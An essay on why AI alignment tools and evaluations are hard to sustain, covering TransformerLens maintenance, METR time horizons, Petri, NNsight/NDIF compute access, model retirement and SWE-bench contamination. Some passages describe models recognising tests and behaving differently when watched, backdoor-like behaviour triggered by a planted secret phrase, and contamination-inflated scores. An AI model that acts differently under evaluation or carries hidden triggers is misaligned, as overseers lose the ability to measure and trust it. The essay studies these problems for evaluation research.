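Adapters need repairs too, and the work grows as more are added. If changes in Hugging Face's code require four hours of repairs a year for each adapter, 48 adapters take 192 hours. Adding 24 a year would bring the number to 192 after six years. Repairs would then take 768 hours a year, and the 192 hours for new adapters would bring the total back to 960. This comparison slightly understates the new design's advantage, since the rewritten models needed repairs as well. Even so, the maintainers can keep the saving only if they eventually drop architectures that nobody studies any more.

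The redesign also reduced compatibility for users. Old experiments still run on version 3, but the developers intend to remove HookedTransformer in the next major version. According to TransformerLens's migration guide, the biggest change in behaviour is that the bridge leaves parameters in their original form instead of rearranging them. A researcher who moves an old experiment to the bridge has to switch the rearrangement back on, or the code may run without errors but produce different numbers.

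A more lasting problem is dependence on Hugging Face. If its developers reorganise their code, an adapter may point to a part that has moved. TransformerLens could stay on an older version of that code, but then it would again lack new models. In a survival analysis, Malviya Thakur and colleagues found that scientific projects that depend heavily on outside packages had about a 12% higher risk of abandonment, although the effect was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for testing many factors.

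On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The Next Web reported that Nvidia promised to keep the platform open. The main worry is that Nvidia will have a say in which architectures get attention first and which chips the code runs on best, and an interpretability library with a few thousand users won't have much influence over either. A sudden loss of access is less of a worry, because nobody can withdraw open code that people have already copied.

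TransformerLens also complicates the complaint that funders pay for new features and neglect maintenance. Supporting a new model architecture adds a feature, but it also keeps the library useful. That may make its upkeep easier to fund. But a grant that paid only for bug fixes and compatibility would have kept version 2 working well while researchers moved to models it couldn't load.

### Tests that models outgrow

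An evaluation can lose its relevance as models improve, even if its code and the software around it stay the same. Suppose a test has 100 tasks. If one model solves 50 and the next solves 65, the gap is about twice what chance would typically produce, so the second model is probably better. If one solves 97 and the next 99, the gap is no bigger than ordinary chance variation, so the scores can no longer be used to tell which model is better.

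In 2026, METR's tasks became too short to measure the strongest models reliably. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to complete it. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put GPT-4, from March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 214 minutes. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. In May, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A reliable estimate requires enough tasks longer than the time horizon being measured.

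Longer tasks would raise the ceiling, but models would soon reach it. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic put the doubling time of these horizons at roughly four months. At that pace, a set of tasks reaching 64 hours instead of 16 would stay useful for eight months longer. If METR wrote 20 tasks of 64 hours and had three skilled people attempt each one, the attempts alone would take 3,840 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. This would not be maintenance in the open-source sense, since the existing tasks still work exactly as they did before.

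Models can also spoil a test by recognising it. A model can often tell from artificial details in a scenario that it is being tested, and the researcher then can't see how it behaves in general. Anthropic raised this problem when it announced version 3.0 of Petri, a tool it has used to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Petri, one model simulates scenarios to probe the model being tested, and a third model scores the transcripts for deception and other misconduct.

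This kind of decay is harder to notice than scores reaching a ceiling, because the scores still look plausible. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it doesn't recognise as tests, and never in those it does. If it recognises 60% of tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 2%. If its successor has the same tendencies but recognises 90% of tests, the measured rate is 0.5%. The successor looks four times safer only because it recognises more tests. Test questions that leak into training data can distort scores in a similar way.

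Anthropic responded with an add-on called Dish, which runs the scenarios with the model's real system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model) and the real software that surrounds the model in use. This makes tests more realistic, but it also gives maintainers something new to keep up with, because companies revise their prompts and products all the time. A scenario that copied a product faithfully in spring may look artificial by autumn.

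The software that runs the tests stays useful longer than the tests themselves. When a test in Inspect becomes too easy for models, researchers can write a harder one in the same framework, and Petri's users can replace the scenarios and keep the program. The second premise therefore fits the frameworks fairly well but fits individual tests poorly. Inspect Evals consists mostly of tests, more than 200 of them, so most of it goes out of date quickly.

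### How long comparable projects stay active

Two studies have measured how long tools from neighbouring fields stay under development. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) covers software that tests whether a model still performs well when someone alters its inputs, often to fool it. The researchers began with 11 established tools, searched GitHub with 43 search terms, and checked 334 more candidates by hand, of which 17 qualified. On 21 January 2026 they counted a project as active if the main version of its code had changed in the previous 180 days. Of the 28 tools, five were active, 22 were inactive, and one had been archived by its owner, which makes a project read-only.

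The lifespan estimates use the Kaplan-Meier method, which can include projects that are still active. Each time a project becomes inactive, the method calculates the fraction of projects still under observation at that age that continued. It multiplies these fractions together to estimate the share of projects that survive to any given age. The median tool became inactive after 40.6 months, and an estimated 30% were still active after five years.

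The same part of the article gives a second set of figures, with a median of 34.7 months and 25.5% active after five years, and does not explain the difference. The two medians differ by 5.9 months, almost exactly 180 days. The stated method dates a project's end to 180 days after its last change, so the second set probably dates it to the last change itself. If so, the two sets are compatible, and the second better matches studies that count a project's life up to its last change.

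The 180-day rule is strict. In the paper's table, 11 of the 28 tools had a change in 2025, but six of those were last changed before the cut-off and count as inactive. Small research projects often develop in bursts, and some of the six may well have resumed since.

Their data also contain some hints that tools lose relevance. PromptBench, a library for testing language models that Microsoft began in 2023, gained 1,386 GitHub stars that year, 1,063 in 2024 and 319 in 2025. It is the one tool that had been archived by its owner by January 2026. CleverHans, from 2016, has the most stars of any tool (6,402) but is inactive. Three of the 28 tools were made for large language models, while almost half target deep learning models in general, so the sample partly reflects what the field cared about some years ago.

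The other study is about fairness tools, which look for unwanted bias in models or try to reduce it. In the abstract of *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (2025), Mim, Vares and colleagues state that they identified 50 projects and that 53% of fairness projects become inactive within three years. The body of the article gives the number of projects as 61 in some places and 62 in another, and it includes neither a survival curve nor the 53% figure. It reports that 32.2% of the projects were active, 62.7% inactive and 5.1% archived, which fits a total of 59. The active and inactive labels are predictions from a statistical model that Mim and colleagues trained on 1,003 other repositories, following the approach of *Is this GitHub Project Maintained?* (2020). The 53% may be right, but it isn't reliable enough to support a strong conclusion.

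Neither sample consists of alignment tools. The robustness tools are more similar to them, because they also have to keep up with changing models and attack methods. But 22 of the 28 robustness tools came from universities, whereas a government institute develops Inspect and a company developed Petri. Malviya Thakur and colleagues found that scientific software had a 14% lower risk of abandonment when its main authors included government staff and an 8% higher risk when they included academics. On that evidence, Inspect should outlast a typical robustness tool.

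Figures like 53% and 30% are less alarming when compared with open source in general. *An Empirical Study on the Survival Rate of GitHub Projects* (Ait, Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot, 2022) followed 1,127 repositories created in 2016 and found that fewer than half survived longer than five years. *Understanding Abandonment and Slowdown Dynamics in the Maven Ecosystem* (Hasan, Yasmin and colleagues, 2025) examined 403,048 libraries from Maven, the main distribution service for Java code, and counted a library as abandoned if it had no release in the last two years. Of the libraries created in each year from 2015 to 2020, between 51% and 59% were abandoned within three years.

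| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Owotogbe and colleagues | 28 robustness tools | 30% active after five years |
| Mim and colleagues | 50 to 62 fairness tools | 53% inactive within three years |
| Ait and colleagues | 1,127 GitHub repositories from 2016 | under 50% survive beyond five years |
| Hasan and colleagues | 403,048 Java libraries | 51–59% abandoned within three years |
| Malviya Thakur and colleagues | 18,247 scientific projects | active for 6.4 of the first 15 years on average |

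The fairness tools have survival rates in the same range as the Java libraries, even though they were judged by a stricter definition of inactivity. The robustness tools look slightly worse than ordinary GitHub projects, but the survival analysis included only 27 of them. In a sample that small, chance alone could shift a 30% survival rate by about 17 percentage points in either direction, to as high as almost 50%. These numbers are not good evidence that such tools become inactive sooner than the average open-source project.

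Malviya Thakur and colleagues, however, found that scientific projects were about 8% less likely to be abandoned at any given point than 36,494 non-scientific ones of similar size, team and starting date. They included only projects with more than 300 recorded changes and at least three authors, so the result leaves out most code that researchers wrote for a single paper and then forgot. Computer science projects had the shortest average life of any field in the sample, at 5.7 years within the 15-year window, and mathematics projects the longest, at 7.9. Code for a particular publication lasted 3.9 years, tools for a particular field 6.5, and infrastructure that serves several fields 7.4. Most of the interpretability projects on Ecosyste.ms are publication code, while Inspect and TransformerLens are closer to the longer-lived tools and infrastructure.

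The gap in lifespan appears when the tools are compared with the kind of successful project that gave the standard remedies their reputation. Hasan and colleagues cite research by Miller and colleagues on npm, the distribution service for JavaScript, where only 15% of widely used packages were abandoned within six years. About 70% of the robustness tools had become inactive within five. Part of the difference comes from the definitions and part from selection, since a package has to survive for a while to become widely used. But the argument for applying those remedies to alignment tools depends on the tools resembling the successful projects, and in lifespan they probably don't.

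Popularity alone doesn't explain the success of those projects. In *Social Popularity of GitHub Projects*, Kaushik and Chahal (2026) analysed more than 73,000 repositories and found that contributors mattered most for survival, and that a lot of attention without enough contributors raised the risk of inactivity. A small audience may therefore spare an alignment tool some of the strain that nearly caused OpenSSL to fail. In *Two Approaches to Survival Analysis of Open Source Python Projects*, Robinson, Koulecar and colleagues (2022) associate long survival with large teams, frequent changes and major releases. TransformerLens has at least had major releases.

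All of these studies measure whether somebody is still working on the code, which is a poor guide to whether the tool is still relevant. Contributors kept fixing bugs and adding models to TransformerLens 2 while its coverage fell behind the field. Any of the survival studies would have counted it as healthy. For interpretability libraries, a better measure would be the delay between a model's release and when the library can load it. For evaluations, it would be the share of current models that still score clearly below the ceiling.

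### When upkeep stops being worth the money

Loss of relevance sets a limit on how long maintenance makes sense. Let *V* be what a tool is worth to its users per year and *C* the yearly cost of upkeep. Let *h* be the time it takes for loss of relevance to halve *V*, even with perfect maintenance. The tool is worth its upkeep for

*t* = *h* × log₂(*V* / *C*).

Suppose a tool is worth $400,000 a year and costs $100,000 a year to maintain. Its value equals its maintenance cost after halving twice, so *t* is twice *h*. If relevance halves every ten years, as it might for a good encryption library, maintenance is worth the cost for twenty years. If it halves every 18 months, maintenance is worth the cost for only three. Eghbal wanted maintainers to be able to plan three to five years ahead, which is at least as long as the second tool would be worth maintaining.

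A larger maintenance budget doesn't help the second tool, but redevelopment might. TransformerLens 3.0 was worth more than a year of effort because it restored the library's coverage and made the next restoration easier. Funding for alignment tools therefore has to include money for redesign, and somebody has to judge every few years whether a redesign is worthwhile. Under the usual open-source model, a foundation pays to maintain software that has proved indispensable, such as encryption libraries, and seldom has to ask whether it will still matter in three years.

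Defenders of the borrowed argument can point out that an inactive tool may still be useful. Owotogbe and colleagues say so repeatedly, and Hasan and colleagues suggest that many long-lived libraries without recent releases had matured. An interpretability library that hasn't been updated for a year still works for a student learning on GPT-2, or for anyone checking a published result on the same model. The 22 inactive robustness tools are therefore not necessarily failures. But this point is much weaker when researchers want to study the newest models, which is the usual reason for running a safety evaluation.

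Others would reply that many tools ought to disappear, as Eghbal thought some open-source projects should, and that a test every current model passes is a fair candidate. Retiring it frees reviewers for newer work. But a laboratory that wants to compare this year's model with one from two years ago needs the same test in the same form, even if the test no longer separates the leading models. Maintainers can meet this need with little work if they keep one fixed version with its software environment, stop improving it, and label it clearly as a historical record.

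The most interesting reply is that AI will make it quick to support new models. Larson is working on a tool that would have Anthropic's Claude draft the foundation of a new adapter, and hopes eventually to automate adapters altogether. If drafting cut the hypothetical 8 hours per adapter to 2, the 24 new architectures would take 48 hours a year, just over a working week. Adapters are a promising job for this because the library has checks that compare each adapter's outputs with those of the original Hugging Face model. A maintainer can check a draft this way, whereas a reviewer at Inspect Evals often has to take a draft on trust when a test's original settings are missing.

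The Claude tool was still in development when version 3.0 came out, and the checks can miss an adapter that attaches a hook point to the wrong place. The model may still give the right answer while the researcher reads the wrong numbers. Adapters also don't suit some architectures. They map a model onto a small set of standard parts, including attention, but Mamba models have no attention and instead carry information forward in a running summary. Larson described version 3.0's support for them as rough and in need of more work. Claude might write the code for such a model in an afternoon, but a researcher first has to decide which of the model's internal quantities are worth looking at.

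## Dependence on frontier models and computing power

The third premise of the borrowed argument is that anyone can run the software. After Heartbleed, a volunteer with an ordinary computer could download OpenSSL, reproduce the flaw and check that the fixed version no longer leaked data. Alignment tools are just as easy to download, but they are of little use without an AI model to study, and studying the largest models requires either very expensive hardware or their owner's permission.

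Copying code costs almost nothing and doesn't leave less of it for anyone else. But time on a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large AI models, is limited. If an experiment occupies a whole server for two hours, the server can run only twelve a day, and a thirteenth researcher has to wait. Money doesn't always shorten the wait. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, compares renting a cluster of GPUs to trying to buy drugs.

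The company that owns a closed model keeps its parameters private and decides who may use it, how much of its workings they can see and when to withdraw it. How much these limits matter depends on what a researcher wants to find out.

### What each kind of access allows

Most evaluations need only black-box access, which means sending inputs to a model and reading its outputs. Inspect and Petri both work with this access alone. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least this much, because it lets them test the actual system and use the same method on a model of any design.

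The same article claims that black-box results necessarily reflect how the system behaves in practice. That is too strong, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use. Black-box testing is also poor at finding rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 10,000. A researcher who tries 1,000 random prompts has less than a 10% chance of seeing it, and would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance. If the behaviour appears only after a secret phrase planted in training, random prompts will almost certainly miss it.

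Internal access means reading or changing a model's parameters and intermediate computations. Interpretability requires this access, because a hook point is useless if the researcher can't reach the numbers passing through it. Casper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that internal access also allows fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and stronger attacks on the model. Both can reveal abilities that ordinary prompts miss.

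Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, put a middle level between the two.

| Access | What researchers get | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Testing behaviour |
| Grey-box | Probabilities of possible next words, some internal values, limited fine-tuning | Measuring rare behaviour, testing what further training brings out |
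| White-box | All internal values, and fine-tuning by any method | Interpretability, searching for hidden behaviour |

Grey-box access can save a great deal of computing power. If a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of beginning its answer with "Yes", a researcher who can see the probabilities learns this from a single query. A researcher with black-box access would have to ask the question tens of thousands of times to estimate it.

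The third premise holds better for evaluation frameworks than for interpretability libraries. Anyone with an account can run Inspect on a commercial model and pay per query, and a volunteer can check most fixes to the framework with a few cheap queries. An interpretability library requires access to a model's parameters, so its users can study only open-weight models or models they have trained themselves, and they need the computing power to run them.

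### How NNsight and NDIF share a large model

NNsight and NDIF came out of a worry that researchers were studying the wrong models. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) looked at 184 interpretability papers and compared the largest open-weight model in each with the best models available, using scores on MMLU, a widely used exam of general knowledge. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored under 40%, although much better open-weight models existed by then. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues attributed part of the gap to engineering and hardware, since a model with 530 billion parameters takes about 1,000 gigabytes (GB) of GPU memory just to load.

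Their solution separates the experiment from the machine that runs the model. One of their examples sets three neurons, which are individual numbers inside the network, to a high value while Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, reads the words "The truth is the". This inverts the meaning of what the model writes, so that it may produce "lie" instead of "truth". With NNsight, the experiment runs like this:

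1. The researcher writes ordinary Python code on a laptop, naming the layer and the neurons to change. The laptop needs a description of the model's structure but not its parameters.
2. NNsight doesn't execute the code straight away. It turns the code into an intervention graph, a list of operations with arrows showing which values each one takes from the model and which it puts back.
3. Adding the setting `remote=True` sends the graph, as a small text file, to NDIF's servers.
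4. NDIF already has the model loaded. For a very large model it has divided the parameters among several machines, each of which receives the whole graph and applies it to its own slice.
5. The servers run the model with the researcher's operations inserted at the right points, and return only the results that the researcher asked to save.

The graph has to follow the order in which the model computes. An experiment can't use a number from layer 20 to change layer 10 in the same run, because layer 20 depends on layer 10. NNsight can catch some mistakes before anything is sent from the laptop by checking the sizes and types of the data without doing the calculation.

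The graph also lets many people share one copy of a model without affecting each other's results, because each experiment works on temporary values and leaves the stored parameters alone. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast this with Garçon, a private system at Anthropic that lets researchers run any code on a model and therefore has to give each of them a separate copy. Petals, an older public system, spreads a model over volunteers' computers, but it has to send large blocks of internal data back and forth whenever a researcher wants to change something. In tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, NDIF was much faster than Petals for such experiments. It was also faster than loading the model on a dedicated machine when the model had at least 3 billion parameters.

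In 2024, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern University for the project. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, a page on a US government award tracker, gives the grant's term as 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028 and lists $6.19 million committed by NSF as of August 2025. In October 2026, the grant had about a year and a half left.

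According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the service runs on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, using Nvidia GPUs that include the H200 and A40. Researchers get a free key. NDIF's *Get Started* lists available models, including several sizes of Llama 3.1 and some DeepSeek-R1 models, and NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* adds OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J and an image generator. Users can also request other models, including checkpoints, which are copies saved at different stages of training.

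Almost anyone can use NNsight, but access to NDIF's computers is restricted. *Get Started* describes the hosted models as open for public use, while *The Fabric* reserves the NSF-funded computing for educational and research users who have a US affiliation or a US collaborator. A student in Nairobi can install NNsight, report a bug and submit a fix, but needs a US collaborator or another very large computer to run the fixed version on a model with 405 billion parameters.

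Dependence on computing power matters less for routine maintenance. NNsight is designed so that researchers can develop an experiment on a small model and then send the same code to a large one. Most faults will therefore show up on the small model, where a volunteer can fix them. The exceptions are faults in the code that divides a model among machines, which someone with several machines has to look for. The server's code is on GitHub for anyone to copy, so the software will survive if the grant ends in 2028 without a replacement, but the loaded models will stay available only if another institution pays to keep them running.

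### The memory and the bill

The cost of running a model starts with the memory it needs. A model's parameters usually take two bytes each, so a model with a trillion parameters needs

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2,000 GB

for the parameters alone. Nvidia gives the memory of one H200 as 141 GB. Servers normally contain eight, which makes 8 × 141 = 1,128 GB, a little over half of what the model needs. Fifteen H200s would hold the parameters with almost nothing to spare for the text being processed or the internal values a researcher wants to save. In practice, the model needs two full servers.

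| Model | Parameters | Memory for parameters | H200s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 16 GB | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 810 GB | 6 |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 1,488 GB | 11 |
| Kimi | 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 15 |

The smallest model in the table would fit on a gaming graphics card with 24 GB of memory. The two largest are open-weight models from Chinese companies. The National Research Platform, which shares computers among American universities, includes both in its *Available Models* list but marks them as still under evaluation.

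Two servers are expensive to rent. Akash Network (2026), which rents out GPUs itself, compared its rivals' prices on 20 August 2026. A server with eight H200s cost $50.44 an hour from CoreWeave, $63.30 from Amazon and $84.80 from Microsoft. At Amazon's price, two servers cost about $127 an hour, so a hundred hours of experiments on the trillion-parameter model would cost nearly $13,000. Keeping the model loaded all year so that anyone could use it would cost $1.1 million. Holori's *p5en.48xlarge*, a price page for the same Amazon server, lists a rate of $39.88 an hour for a one-year commitment, or about $700,000 a year for two servers.

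NDIF doesn't pay these prices, because it uses a supercomputer that NSF already supports. NSF's $9 million comes to $2.25 million a year. If NDIF had to pay Amazon's hourly rate, running one trillion-parameter model would use half of that, leaving the other half for software development and everything else. The nearly $4 million that companies pledged after Heartbleed would run the same model for about three and a half years.

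Sharing servers makes the expense bearable. If ten researchers each rent an eight-GPU server for an eight-hour day to keep a model loaded while they think and write code, they spend about $5,060 in total at Amazon's price, even if each does only six minutes of computing. Sharing one server would cost them $506, and it would still be idle for seven of the eight hours. Low use is common in exploratory work, and NDIF is designed to take advantage of this by accepting jobs that last a fraction of a second.

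Researchers can also compress a model. At one byte per parameter, the trillion-parameter model would take 1,000 GB and fit on a single server, which halves the bill. Developers already release some large models in compressed form. Compression rounds the numbers that interpretability researchers study, though. The rounding may not matter much for tests of behaviour, but a tiny error can change which expert a mixture-of-experts model chooses, so researchers studying that choice may end up studying a slightly different model.

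Ordinary open-source projects need paid servers too. OpenSSL spent part of its small income on them, and the Python community has to keep a huge collection of packages available for download. But if a project's download server shuts down, people who already have the software can keep using it, and someone can host a copy elsewhere the same day. Without NDIF's servers, a researcher with a laptop could no longer examine a 405-billion-parameter model at all. Some open-source projects do depend this heavily on another party's service. Volunteer-written apps for reading Twitter, for example, stopped working after the company barred third-party apps in January 2023. But no foundation could have restored those apps by paying a maintainer, and nobody cites them as a model of sustainability.

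### Models that their owners withdraw

When a maintainer abandons an open-source library, its users stop getting fixes but still have the code. The licence allows someone else to copy it, rename it if necessary and continue maintaining it. If a company withdraws a closed model, it keeps the parameters on its servers or deletes them, and only the company can bring the model back.

In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat studies that had used OpenAI's models and had appeared at two leading software engineering conferences in 2024. They ran into both problems in one study, which used models to summarise computer code. Its authors hadn't recorded which versions of the supporting libraries they used, and some of the functions had since disappeared. Angermeir and colleagues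 fixed this by installing older versions. However, most of the study had run on code-davinci-002, a model OpenAI no longer offered, so they could not repeat that part.

The reproduction effort started with 85 articles, of which 69 used OpenAI's models. Only 18 of those came with material that looked complete, and only five could be run. Two of the five reproduced in part and none fully. Most failures had ordinary causes, such as missing scripts. Withdrawn models stopped at least four studies, and this was the only obstacle that better record-keeping by the original researchers could not have prevented.

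Recording the exact model version would have helped in another case. An earlier study reported that models correctly translated 79.9% of Python programs into other languages. Angermeir and colleagues repeated the experiment fifteen times with GPT-4 and put the plausible range at 45.6% to 55.3%. The original article hadn't said exactly which version of GPT-4 it used, so they had to pick one. The original result may have been wrong, or GPT-4 may have changed between versions, and nobody outside OpenAI can easily find out which.

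Model retirement is a large problem in medicine. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify AI models named in the abstracts of biomedical articles, and checked a sample by hand. They then matched the 50 most common models with their retirement dates. Of 8,931 mentions in 5,242 articles, 41.6% involved a model whose owner had withdrawn it, or planned to, within two years of publication. For models with a retirement date, the typical gap between publication and retirement was about a year and a half.

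Some models disappeared sooner than that. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.5 in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025, and a third of the 172 papers that used it came out after that. OpenAI has scheduled GPT-4 for retirement on 23 October 2026 and the original GPT-5, released in August 2025, for 11 December. Companies retire old models partly because they occupy GPUs that could serve newer, more popular ones. Wolfrath and colleagues assumed that a model stays the same until its retirement. They may therefore have underestimated the problem, because a company can alter a model without changing its name.

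Biomedical researchers may rely on commercial models more than alignment researchers do, so the 41.6% figure doesn't carry over directly. But shared tests of AI models have the same weakness. When engineers add a published test to Inspect Evals, they check that the new code gives nearly the same score as the original. If the original researchers tested GPT-4, engineers won't be able to run that model after 23 October. A different score from a newer model could mean that the code is faulty or simply that the models differ. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend preferring open-weight models when results must be reproducible for a long time, and archiving the parameters with the article.

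Even open-weight models can become hard to access if a researcher relies on somebody else to host them. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that on 17 August 2026, ten of the fifteen models the study had named could no longer be queried, nine of them less than ten weeks after...

The ten included Gemma 3 12B from Google and DeepSeek-V3.1, and anyone can still download the parameters of both. At two bytes per parameter, Gemma needs 24 GB, so a researcher could run it on a single good GPU. DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion parameters and needs more than 1,300 GB, which is more than a server with eight H200s can hold.

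### What outside researchers could reach in 2026

In 2026, anyone with an account could pay to send prompts to most of the closed models that companies had released. OpenAI and Anthropic have also run researcher access programmes that give approved applicants free credit for queries, up to $1,000 in OpenAI's case. One repetition of the translation experiment cost Angermeir and colleagues about $30, so $1,000 would pay for about 33 repetitions. These programmes help students and small groups afford black-box access, but they don't let them examine the models' internals.

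A few organisations get access to a model before its release. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Short access periods also make maintenance more urgent. If a tool fails on the new model and takes two working days to repair, an evaluator with five working days of access loses 40% of that time, and one with 20 loses 10%. Outside maintainers can't prevent this by testing the tool in advance, because they don't have the model. Companies restrict access to some models further because those models have dangerous capabilities.

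Internal access to closed models is rarer. Charnock and colleagues interpret "best practice" in the European code as black-box access and "more innovative" as white-box access, so on their reading, the ordinary standard doesn't require companies to give evaluators access to a model's internals. Companies worry that internal values could help someone reconstruct the model or steal its parameters.

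Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, proposed a way for researchers to study closed models. A company, or a neutral host it trusts, would run the model behind NNsight, so that researchers could examine and change its computations without holding the parameters. The host would also limit how much data could leave. If all users together could download 10 GB a day, copying a 2,000 GB model would take 200 days of conspicuous traffic. The arrangement looks technically feasible, but the company would have to agree to it and keep old models running so that researchers could repeat earlier experiments.

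### What open models can answer

Open-weight models are the best answer to these problems, because nobody can withdraw them and they are not far behind closed models. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, found in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The gap on its capabilities index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A researcher who can wait about four months can therefore study the internals and behavior of a model about as capable as the current closed ones.

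Four months is an average over many kinds of task, and some gaps are wider. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for hacking skills and about seven for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't have trained on, and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The lag is also measured backwards, from an open model to the earlier closed model it matches. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in June that the open-weight GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the same scale, while the best closed model scored 60, and we can't infer from the 3.4-month lag when an open model will reach 60.

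For interpretability, the lag between what companies release and what researchers can afford to run is probably longer than the lag between closed and open models. Better open-weight models were available for the 60.6% of papers that studied weak ones. Releasing more model weights wouldn't have helped those researchers much, but a larger shared computing service might have.

Open models are especially useful for testing research methods. To test a technique for finding hidden behaviours, a researcher can train such a behaviour into an open model and see whether the technique finds it. This experiment requires access to the parameters, so an open model is the better subject even if it is less capable. Open models are also useful for studying how language models in general store facts or follow instructions, particularly if the same result appears in models from several developers.

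Researchers can't use open models to settle questions about one company's product. Whether the newest Claude recognises that it is being tested depends on how Anthropic trained it, and two models with the same score on a capability index may have been trained very differently. They also can't use open models to find out in time whether a danger has first appeared in the most capable closed model, because the open equivalent arrives months after the public has begun using the original. A method that detects deception in five open models would be worth trying on a closed one, but only the owner, or someone the owner gives access to, can try it.

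## Tools and tests that cannot be fully published

The fourth premise of the borrowed argument is that publishing is safe. Open-source software depends on this more than it may seem, because a developer can't grant an open licence only to people who look trustworthy. The usual standard for what counts as open source is the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), which lists ten requirements for a licence and gives the reasoning behind most of them. Three of them rule out selective publication:

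- The licence must not exclude any person or group. It may remind users to obey export laws, but it may not write those restrictions into its own terms.
- The licence must not exclude any field of use. The examples given are business and genetic research. If a developer released a biology test on condition that nobody used it for weapons work, the test would not be open source.
- Everyone who receives a copy gets the same rights automatically. This stops a developer from closing the software indirectly, for example with a non-disclosure agreement.

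These requirements let outsiders maintain the software. The Open Source Initiative argues that independent peer review requires people to be able to experiment with code and share their changes, as well as read it. A user who finds a fault must be able to fix the code, run the new version and share the fix. If the maintainer quits, someone else must be able to continue without asking permission.

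The Definition doesn't require anyone to publish. A company can keep a program to itself or share it with a few approved partners, who then have only the rights the company grants them. If the company loses interest, the partners may not be allowed to pass the program on to someone who would maintain it.

Developers of alignment tools have three reasons to withhold material, and each requires a different precaution. Publishing a test can spoil it, because models learn the answers. Publication can also spread dangerous knowledge. Some tests can do harm when run, even if they contain no secrets.

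### Questions that end up in the training data

Companies train language models on large amounts of internet text. If a test's questions and answers are online, they may end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. The model's score then partly reflects memorization.

The best-documented case is SWE-bench, a test of programming ability that researchers released in 2023. Each problem comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. The model receives a bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and has to write a fix. The fix counts as correct if it passes automated tests that the model can't see. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three reviewing each, and kept 500 good ones as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies used it as a standard measure until 23 February 2026, when OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified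 no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and recommended that everyone stop reporting scores on it.

OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers examining each one. It found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49, the tests required some detail of the solution, such as a function name that the problem description never mentioned. In 26, they tested for features that the description left out, and the other seven had miscellaneous faults. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the 82 faulty ones would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

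To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem. Each model could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Google's model produced one repair from little more than the problem's identification number. GPT-5 had the answers and might have leaked them, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases. The results show that the models had been trained on some of the material, but they don't measure how much the models' scores benefited.

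GPT-5.2's results suggest that contamination could raise a score by as much as half a year of apparent progress. The model solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in at least one case its written reasoning drew on knowledge of the project's later release notes. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points, and the best score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months. The comparison is rough because earlier models may have seen the solutions too, and GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of them.

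Keeping SWE-bench secret would not have prevented this, since the repairs were already on GitHub. OpenAI recommended that researchers put passwords on their test files and include canary strings, unique pieces of text that let a company find the files and remove them from its training data. Both precautions work only if the answers are not already public. OpenAI also asked for more tests written privately by experts, though it admitted that these take a lot of resources. It switched to the public part of another test, SWE-bench Pro, where it found some contamination, but less.

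To test a closed model, an evaluator usually has to send the questions to the company that owns it, and the company could keep them even if the test is otherwise private. A contract can forbid that, but the evaluator can't easily check whether the company complies. Evaluators can avoid the problem with an open-weight model by running it on their own computers.

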